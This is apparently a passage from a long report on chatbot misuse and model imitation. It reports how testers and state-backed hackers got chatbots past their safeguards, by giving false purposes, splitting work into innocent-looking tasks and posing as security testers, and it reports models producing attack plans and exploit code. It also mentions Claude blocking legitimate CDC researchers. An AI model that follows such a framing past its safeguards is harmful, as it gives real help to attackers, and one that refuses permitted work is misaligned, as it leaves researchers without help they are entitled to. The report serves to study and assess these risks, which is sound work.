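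Every platform suggested a method and a target, and three also suggested when to attack. GAO consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies to check whether the plans were viable. Its investigators also visited the suggested locations and confirmed that the materials were on sale. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that they found mistakes, including roads in the wrong place on a map. GAO did not build a bomb and could not verify every step. It used "viable" to mean that someone could probably carry out a plan made with the information, not that the attack would succeed.

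GAO's concern is that the platforms turned existing information into a plan within hours, which it says would otherwise take weeks or months. But GAO had no comparison group of people who planned the same attacks without AI, so it did not measure how much time the chatbots saved. The testers were also professional investigators, who may have been better than a novice at noticing what a plan still lacked. The tests therefore show that persistent users could get past the safeguards, but not how much the chatbots helped them.

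Four tests are also too few to estimate a success rate. If every attempt had the same 47% chance of success, four in a row would succeed about 5% of the time, so four out of four is good evidence only that the chance was higher than about 47%. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) points out that GAO's summary doesn't report how often ordinary users could get the same results.

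Each platform refused requests, removed information or suspended an account at some point. According to Brinsa, one company suspended the testers' account only after the test had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error.

OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found three that fell short of its current policies. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that an unnamed company sorted the responses to more than 300 prompts into rough thirds: harmless answers, refusals, and attempts to steer the user towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that the testers had still got the information they wanted. Both accounts can be true because a plan can consist mostly of answers that are harmless separately. Glukhov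 and colleagues identified this weakness in filters that judge one exchange at a time.

Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models, and all four companies said their products had improved since. Two of the models in FAR.AI's July comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, came out after GAO's tests. But GAO's testers could change their approach after a refusal, while FAR.AI used fixed attacks.

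### Users who reveal a violent aim

Some chatbots help users plan violent attacks without any jailbreak. In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit, and the broadcaster CNN tested ten chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and the bombing of synagogues. Their prompts included clues to the user's motives, such as racist remarks and terms used on misogynist forums.

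Eight of the ten chatbots gave help in more than half of their responses, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Perplexity helped in all of its responses and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and My AI refused more than half the time, and only Claude consistently tried to talk the user out of violence, doing so in 76% of its responses. Gizmodo considered the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour, so small differences between the chatbots may mean little, but the large difference between Perplexity and the two that mostly refused is harder to dismiss.

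Claude's good result here is consistent with its failure in GAO's test. The CCDH and CNN testers revealed a violent motive to see whether the chatbots would take it into account. A model can do this well and still accept an innocent reason for the same request. Similarly, FAR.AI found that models that refused nearly every plain request differed greatly in how well they resisted attacks.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

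In June 2026 a single reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict a commercial chatbot. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version for vetted partners with fewer safeguards. The government then learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

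On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

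The government cited national security but gave few reasons. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the concern and that officials had told it a jailbreak was the cause. An obvious argument for acting quickly was that Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, so the safeguards were what kept the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic had called too dangerous to release widely. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought the company had provided the legal case against itself by describing its product as a munition.

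Anthropic complied but objected. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the technique as a narrow jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws the model found were minor and already known. It also said that red-teamers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before the release without finding a universal jailbreak, and that it had never promised narrow ones were impossible. It argued that requiring every company to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a transparent process set out in law.

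Some observers suspected other motives. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and in February it had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the output in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't show how well Fable resists new ones. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, in addition to those already blocked because of Fable's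 unusually large safety margin. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. In a letter, Lutnick reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future releases and notify it of malicious activity. The government also obtained a fix for the reported jailbreak.

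### Why it matters what weaker models can do

The strongest part of Anthropic's case was that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities in its tests, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, even the small and older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw.

If these results are right, jailbreaking Fable gave an attacker nothing that another model would not have provided. Suspending it would not have kept the flaws from criminals, but it did take a tool away from programmers trying to fix them. Anthropic generally wants models to find flaws that others can already find, because knowing about a flaw helps defenders more than attackers. The company aims to stop Fable from finding vulnerabilities that only Fable or a top human expert could find, and from turning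 flaws into working attacks.

The comparison covers only the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. Those were easy to find, but in another codebase the same technique might find harder ones that weaker models would miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but it ran the comparison itself and had a strong commercial interest in the result. A government official with only Amazon's report and a few days to decide could not have been sure what else the technique could do.

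### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the problem was that the government and the company had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic proposes to score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain, or uplift: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other public models.
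- Breadth: how many different targets or types of attack it works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores determines one of five levels, from CJS-0 (none) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the result but never lower it. They might raise it if a jailbreak, even a narrow and unreliable one, revealed an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, or if the company had no quick way to block the technique.

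A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment with a rating of CJS-0. A jailbreak that makes a current model find Log4Shell gets this rating, even if the jailbreak is on a public forum and works on the first try, because every scanner now detects that flaw. The same output would have rated higher in December 2021, when the flaw was new.

By this reasoning, the Amazon technique would also rate CJS-0, if Anthropic's comparison covered everything the technique could do. The jailbreak that led to the suspension might therefore not count as a security problem on the company's scale. Measuring the difference a jailbreak makes is a sensible approach, even if it isn't surprising that a company would propose such a scale after losing its main product for more than two weeks.

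The rating falls whenever anyone releases an equally capable model, even a poorly protected one. This correctly describes the effect of one more jailbreak, but it also lets each company treat its own weaknesses as minor because its competitors have the same ones. The scale covers only hacking. In biology, where a chatbot might mainly help by explaining known methods to a novice, a scanner or a list of known flaws would not show how much a jailbreak added.

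### Misuse that companies have found

Threat reports, unlike tests, show some of what people have actually tried to do with chatbots. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation.

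The hackers included a Russian-aligned group that spied on more than 20 organisations and Chinese undergraduates who ran an operation producing exploits, according to CyberScoop. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) describes another group that used AI to build a system for rewriting its malware whenever security software detected it, until it escaped detection. Users in China, Russia and Yemen sought help with weapons software or with intelligence gathering and procurement for weapons programmes. ABC News reports that the users in Yemen tried to build missiles and failed. Someone also asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful, according to the radio station WDBO.

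These cases show that spies, criminals and people developing weapons want what chatbots can provide. They are weaker evidence of how much the chatbots helped. Anthropic can see users' conversations with its chatbots, but often not what happened afterwards, and a request for help with a virus doesn't show that the user had a laboratory or the skill to use the answer.

In an earlier study, Anthropic examined 832 Claude accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to produce malware or other offensive tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users were now distinguished by how they organised the AI's work rather than by their technical skill. The sample includes only people who were caught, so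 it would miss attackers who hid their purpose better or ran a model on their own computers.

One espionage campaign clearly depended on deceiving the model. According to ISACA, an association for information security professionals, a Chinese state-backed group had Claude carry out 80–90% of each operation, and people stepped in at only four to six decision points per intrusion. When Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025, it said the attackers had split their work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was working for a security firm testing a client's defences. Glukhov and colleagues had warned in 2023 about splitting tasks, and the security firm LayerX has also used the security-testing cover story on Claude.

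### Misuse that needed no jailbreak

Other users simply asked ChatGPT for dangerous information. After an upgrade, hundreds of people asked it about poisons, and biology experts judged some of the answers "dangerously accurate", according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. The article also mentions the opposite error, in which Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. If a company blocks more biology questions to prevent dangerous answers, it will also block more legitimate researchers unless it can tell them apart from other users.

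Several people who committed violence had used chatbots. ABC News cites authorities who say that gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, and ASIS International lists attackers in Las Vegas and Finland. These cases don't show that the attacks depended on chatbots. A gunman may learn little from a chatbot that he couldn't find with a search engine, and the cases, like GAO's tests, have no comparison group.

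In the Canadian case, the important failure came after OpenAI had detected a problem. Its staff flagged an account linked to Jesse Van Rootselaar for use related to violence, and the company banned it in June 2025. Eight months later, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had not told the police because it saw no sign of an imminent attack, according to LexisNexis (2026), and the family of a badly injured girl is suing it over that decision. Even with a stronger classifier, OpenAI would still have had to decide what to do about the person behind the account. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026.

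Attackers can also avoid the companies by using a model whose refusal training someone else has already removed. They don't need a jailbreak, and no company can see what they do with the model. In April 2026, researchers backed by the Department of Homeland Security told lawmakers that extremists were increasingly turning to "uncensored" models without built-in safeguards, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Such models are now good enough to be useful for hacking. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, was competitive with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured cybersecurity tasks, though weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Kimi 2.5 came out about two months after Opus 4.5.

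Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground marketplaces sell jailbroken models, custom models and hacking services that use AI. Someone who buys a jailbroken commercial model doesn't need the skill to jailbreak it, so even a difficult jailbreak can end up helping novices. When access is stolen or resold, a company that bans the account may only inconvenience the reseller.

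The most recent government evidence comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). On 24 November 2026, it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial models. Better refusals in the leading chatbots would not have stopped those who used open models. The companies could have stopped the others only by recognising the resold accounts or the traffic passing through them.

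The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the methods were not new. This broadly fits an earlier NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI would help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities, leading to more attacks on unpatched systems. The NCSC said in November that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

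## Imitation experiments: how much of a model its answers can teach

The quality of an imitation model depends on how much information the teacher's answers carry and on what the student can already do. Researchers have been measuring both since 2023, mostly by training open-weight students on a larger model's output and comparing them with that teacher.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

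*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) pointed out that the probabilities a network gives to wrong answers contain much of what it has learned. A network that recognises a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times higher than it gives "carrot", which is information the label "BMW" alone doesn't contain.

Trained networks are usually so confident that these small probabilities hardly affect a student's training, so Hinton and colleagues make them larger. A network first computes a score z for every option, then turns the scores into probabilities:

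pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Raising it moves probability from the favourite to the other options. The student then learns by minimising a loss with two parts:

loss = w × T² × (−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ) + (1 − w) × (−log q_correct)

In the first part, p stands for the teacher's softened probabilities and q for the student's at the same temperature, and the sum is smallest when they match. The second part is ordinary training on the correct answer, at a temperature of 1. The number w sets the balance between the two parts, and Hinton and colleagues got their best results with most of the weight on the first. The factor T² keeps the first part's influence on training from shrinking as the temperature rises.

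They tried this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 mistakes on the test. A smaller one made 146 after ordinary training, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. In another trial, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected its tendency to guess 3 too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

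### What text alone leaves out

A customer of a chatbot gets words, not probabilities. Training on them uses a simpler loss, the same one as in supervised fine-tuning:

loss = −Σ log q(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the token the teacher generated at position t, and q is the probability the student assigns to it given the prompt and the tokens before it.

A single word sampled from the teacher carries less information than the teacher's full probabilities. Suppose the vocabulary has three words, and after "The soup is" the teacher gives "hot" 70%, "warm" 25% and "cold" 5%. One student has learned exactly these numbers, while another has swapped those for "warm" and "cold". If the teacher writes "hot", both students have the same loss, −log 0.7, or about 0.36, so the example doesn't distinguish them. Training on it also pushes both towards giving "hot" 100%. With the full probabilities,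 the losses are 0.75 for the first student and 1.07 for the second, so a single query is enough to detect the mistake.

Sampling the teacher's answer repeatedly helps, because the average loss over many sampled words approaches the loss with full probabilities. But it takes about 475 samples to estimate the 5% probability of "cold" with a standard error of one percentage point. Real models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, and the same preceding text rarely comes up twice, so the student usually sees only one choice for each preceding text. *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation* (2026) notes that many partial solutions to reasoning problems have several valid next steps, but the student learns only the one the teacher took.

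The loss of information matters less in practice than in the toy example. A 1,000-token answer contains 1,000 such choices, many in similar situations, and a student model already trained on the language can infer much of what is missing.

### Training on the student's own attempts

A student model that learns only from its teacher's text practises only in situations the teacher gets into. When people use it, it continues its own text, including its mistakes, which can lead it into situations it hasn't practised. If the chance of this were 2% at each of 50 steps, it would happen at least once in 64% of its answers.

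On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the answers. At each token the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given, and training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models:

D = Σ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)]

The student's probabilities, q, come first here, so the loss mainly penalises words that have a high probability under the student and a low one under the teacher. The method needs the teacher's probabilities for text the teacher didn't write, so it suits a company distilling its own model but not an ordinary API customer.

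A customer could still ask the teacher to take over partway through the student's attempt, which requires only text. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) tested training in which the teacher and student each take some of the turns. On 100 programming tasks, a student with 4 billion parameters solved 20% after 3,000 examples of this kind, compared with 13% after on-policy distillation. With more data it reached 26%, while a student that imitated only the teacher's successful attempts peaked at 20%.

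The teacher can also act as a grader for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it any. The student writes several answers to a question, the grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. In the method DeepSeek uses, the push that each answer gets is:

A = (score − average score) / standard deviation

If one answer in four scores 1 and the rest score 0, training pushes the student toward the good answer with a weight of +1.73 and away from each of the others with a weight of −0.58. If all four fail, the scores are equal and the student learns nothing. A grader can therefore improve only a student that sometimes succeeds, whereas a worked answer can show a student something it would never have produced on its own.

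*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of how it built its reasoning model, describes a cheap way to obtain a grader. The company asked an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled. It kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and used them to train a reward model. DeepSeek was using its own model, but anyone can ask a commercial chatbot which of two answers is better. A model trained with such a grader picks up the grader's faults. DeepSeek saw the reward rise while performance in programming contests fell, and it used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final round.

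### Alpaca and Vicuna

The first imitation models were trained on text, the simplest of these methods. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started with Meta's base model LLaMA 7B and 175 tasks written by people. They used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 more tasks in the same style, with answers, for less than $500. Training LLaMA on these examples took three hours on eight chips and cost under $100. Five of the authors then compared answers from Alpaca and OpenAI's model without knowing which was which, and preferred Alpaca 90 times and OpenAI's model 89 times.

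To make Vicuna, LMSYS downloaded about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a website called ShareGPT, so it didn't have to query a model for training data. It then trained LLaMA 13B on these conversations for about $300. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reports that Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's when GPT-4 graded both models' answers to 80 questions. LMSYS called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific", but many people in the industry concluded that companies such as OpenAI would soon have no advantage.

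Alpaca often made up facts, for example wrongly naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. Vicuna was poor at reasoning and mathematics, and GPT-4 was not very good at grading mathematics or code.

### Style without substance

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether the resemblance went any deeper. They trained GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT, public chat servers and an existing dataset. About 70 paid raters compared the trained models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which. The raters judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

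On tests with right answers, however, the students did no better than the base models they started from, and sometimes did worse. This was true across general knowledge, factual questions and programming. Using a larger base model improved the results, but adding imitation data barely helped.

The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the LLaMA base model also did so 13% of the time and the student with the most training 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Raters with no expert knowledge and little time to check could easily assume such answers were correct. The researchers had also left out programming prompts because the raters couldn't reliably judge them, so the comparison didn't cover one of the students' weak areas.

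Copying ChatGPT on a narrower task worked better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers about the kind of facts found on Wikipedia, then trained separate student models on them. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, a test of such facts on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Base model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After targeted imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
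| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The targeted data closed more than half of the gap for the larger model. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying one skill is feasible, but matching ChatGPT broadly from a weak base model would take data on a scale closer to pretraining. Their dataset was about a thousand times smaller than that. They acknowledged that they had tried only simple ways of collecting data and had not used the teacher as a grader.

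### Reasoning traces

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 along with six smaller models trained on its output. DeepSeek had taught R1 to write its reasoning traces mainly by reinforcement learning. It made the smaller models by ordinary supervised fine-tuning of open-weight Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples, most of which included R1's reasoning.

The results were far better than those of 2023. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems and its 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6%. Even the smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9%, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, which doesn't write a trace, solved 9.3%. But the smallest student wasn't better than GPT-4o in general. It scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while GPT-4o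 scored 49.9%, and it scored about half as high as GPT-4o on a programming test.

DeepSeek also compared distillation with giving a small model the same kind of training as R1. Reinforcement learning alone brought a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to 47.0% on AIME, while distillation brought the same starting model to 72.6%.

Within weeks, academics did something similar with much less data. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,029 difficult questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a trace and an answer for each. They dropped questions that two Qwen models could already solve, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to mark the attempts. From the rest, they picked 1,000 that covered many subjects and had long traces. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The student solved 50.0% of the AIME problems, up from 26.7% before training,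 while its teacher solved 60.0%. The student reached 56.7% when the researchers added the word "Wait" to stop it from ending its reasoning too early.

Other groups also published their data. Sky-T1 learned from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model, and Bespoke-32B learned from R1. All the models in the table have 32 billion parameters.

| Model | Teacher | Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
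|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | none | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1-32B, without "Wait" | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3% | 82.4% | 56.8% |
| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

The first thousand good examples produced about half of the total gain on AIME and most of the gain on MATH-500, an easier set of competition problems. The remaining gain took hundreds of times more data. The comparison is rough because the teacher models differ and AIME has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth more than three percentage points.

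The figure of 1,000 also understates the work, because Muennighoff and colleagues selected those examples from 59,000 traces they had already collected. Training on 1,000 traces chosen at random gave an AIME score of 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, which is not a statistically significant improvement over the selected 1,000, and took 394 chip-hours instead of seven.

At least three differences could explain why these students did so much better than Alpaca and Vicuna. The most obvious is that they learned from traces, which show every step of a calculation, including the checking and backtracking, rather than just the result. The Qwen models of 2025 were also much stronger than LLaMA 13B, and Gudibande and colleagues had found that a better base model helps more than extra imitation data. Finally, the new experiments concentrated on mathematics, where method matters more than the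 number of facts a model has stored. None of the experiments separated the effects of these differences.

### Teaching a new ability or drawing out an old one

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the 1,000 examples just activated an ability to reason that was "already present", because the base model's pretraining data included a great deal of reasoning. Claude judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces to have reached the right answer, which fits this explanation well, since the student can't have been learning mainly from correct solutions. It could still have learned to work at length and check its steps.

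*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) also supports this reading. It studied students whose teacher was a copy of themselves with extra information about the problem. Most of the gain came from the teacher's reasoning before answering, which the students learned to do even in the mode meant for direct answers. The extra information wasn't necessary. The small model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct gained 3.6 points from a copy of itself and 13.8 from a sister model that writes reasoning traces.

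The best evidence for the opposite view comes from *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), which trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 920 of R1's traces. If distillation only made the base model's best work more frequent, the base model should occasionally match the student when given several tries. But with eight tries per problem, the base model solved 46.9% of the AIME problems at least once, while the student averaged 61.2% with a single try and solved 82.7% at least once in eight. The student also beat three versions of the base model trained by reinforcement learning on 8,000 to 57,000 problems, the best of which averaged 50.6%.

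However, with only eight tries, this comparison would miss a solution that the base model finds once in a thousand attempts, even though that solution is in some sense within its ability. This matters little to someone who wants a useful model, since an ability that appears so rarely is nearly useless until training makes it appear more often.

The experiments' results are consistent if one separates method from knowledge. A few hundred traces can change how a student approaches a problem, which can let it solve problems it almost never solved before, but they can't add many facts. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) found a similar division even when the student matched the teacher's full probabilities. Early in pretraining, a moderate amount of distillation improved both reasoning and recall. Once the student had learned a great deal,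 stronger influence from the teacher moved it towards reasoning at the expense of recall.

The drawing-out view is the more worrying one for a model's owner. If 1,000 traces are enough and it hardly matters whether their answers are right, many sources could supply them. Muennighoff and colleagues later replaced Gemini's traces with R1's, according to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

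### Copying agents

Much of the commercial value of chatbots now lies in work as agents, where a model writes commands, reads the output and decides what to do next. The record of such a session, called a trajectory, can serve as training data, as an answer can. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, turned questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow into tasks that a computer could check. They collected 8,100 successful trajectories on the same tasks from each of four teacher models, then trained two sizes of Qwen3 on each set. All scores in the table are from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work.

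| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average turns per task | Actions preceded by a relevant check | Student, 8 billion parameters | Student, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 2.5% | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 7.3% | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 6.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 13.4% | 10.5% | 20.6% |

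Claude was the strongest teacher, but it produced the weakest students. Yang, Tao and colleagues attribute this to how much of the teacher's process is visible. DeepSeek's model tends to look at a file before changing it and check the result afterwards, so its transcripts show what each action was based on. Claude solves the same task in half as many turns and shows less of the process, presumably because it does more of the work internally, where it isn't recorded.

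Further tests support this. The longest of DeepSeek's solutions to a task made slightly worse training data than the shortest, so length alone wasn't the reason. When the researchers left the observation steps out of the training, the larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%, though part of that drop came from training on fewer steps. In a fairer comparison, removing the relevant checks lowered the score to 17.2%, while removing the same number of steps at random lowered it to 19.1%.

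No student came close to matching its teacher. Even with 15,300 trajectories, the larger student reached 24.3%, about seven times its score before training but well below DeepSeek's 39.3%. A student can learn to check a file before editing it and still lack a better model's knowledge of what to look for.

### When a stronger teacher helps less

The same thing happens in mathematics. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 teacher models solve the same 5,000 problems and trained five base models on each teacher's solutions. The smallest student, Qwen2.5-3B, averaged 34.2% over four tests when trained on solutions from Qwen3-8B, its best teacher. It averaged 29.6% with R1, a far larger and stronger model, and only 22.9% with GPT-OSS-120B. For Qwen3-14B as the student, R1 was nearly as good as the best teacher.

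Yang, Lai and colleagues explain this by how well the teacher's writing suits the student. Text that the student would have written anyway teaches it little, and text that is too foreign is hard to absorb. They measure the balance with a ratio:

RSR = (sum of token ranks) / (sum of −log q)

The rank of a token is its place in the student's list of likely next tokens, and q is the probability the student gives it. A token the student ranks second, with a probability of 10%, has a ratio of 2 / 2.3, or about 0.9. It is somewhat surprising but still among the student's top choices. A token ranked 500th, with a probability of 0.1%, has a ratio of about 72. Solutions with a low overall ratio made better training data, and the ratio predicted the order of the teachers well for every student, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 in absolute value.

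Imitation sometimes fails for a trivial reason, such as how the teacher's output is formatted. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) found that trajectories from OpenAI's o3-mini made a student worse at programming tasks, while those from Claude and a Qwen model helped. o3-mini often put its reasoning in one turn and its action in the next, and the student learned to reason without ever acting. When the researchers joined the two turns, the same data worked. A teacher's brevity can also limit what the student learns. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), two teachers were equally accurate, but one had learned to keep its reasoning short, and its student scored about two points lower than the other's.

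A weaker teacher is not generally better. *Perceive, Interact, Reason* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images and raised its accuracy from 34.1% to 37.6% with an open-weight teacher and to 39.8% with GPT-5. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) argues that the benefits of a strong teacher often outweigh any mismatch with the student, largely because a strong teacher solves more problems and so supplies more usable data. The experiment with Claude and DeepSeek excluded that advantage by using only tasks that all four teachers had solved. Without this restriction, an imitator would get successful trajectories from Claude for many tasks on which DeepSeek fails.

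### More data, or better data

Collecting more trajectories from the same teacher brings modest gains once a student is competent. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) trained a student that already scored 47.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Using 838 different trajectories instead of 250, with the same total amount of training text, raised the result from 48.3% to 50.6%. Training on failed attempts left the student at 46.8%, slightly below its starting score. Failed attempts were more useful to Yang, Tao and colleagues, whose larger student improved slightly more from 2,500 failures by DeepSeek's model than from 8,100 successes by Claude. Their student was close to useless at first, so it had to learn basic routines that the first study's student had probably already learned.

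The choice of tasks can matter more than their number. In *SWE-Next* (2026), a student with 14 billion parameters did better on a standard test of fixing software than an earlier project's student with 32 billion. The researchers credit tasks they checked by running the code, and found no sign that a stronger teacher was responsible. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) used known solutions to build trajectories for problems the teacher normally fails. These trajectories raised the share of problems a student solved by eight percentage points. An imitator can therefore get more out of a teacher by adding information of its own.

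### Behaviour and parameters

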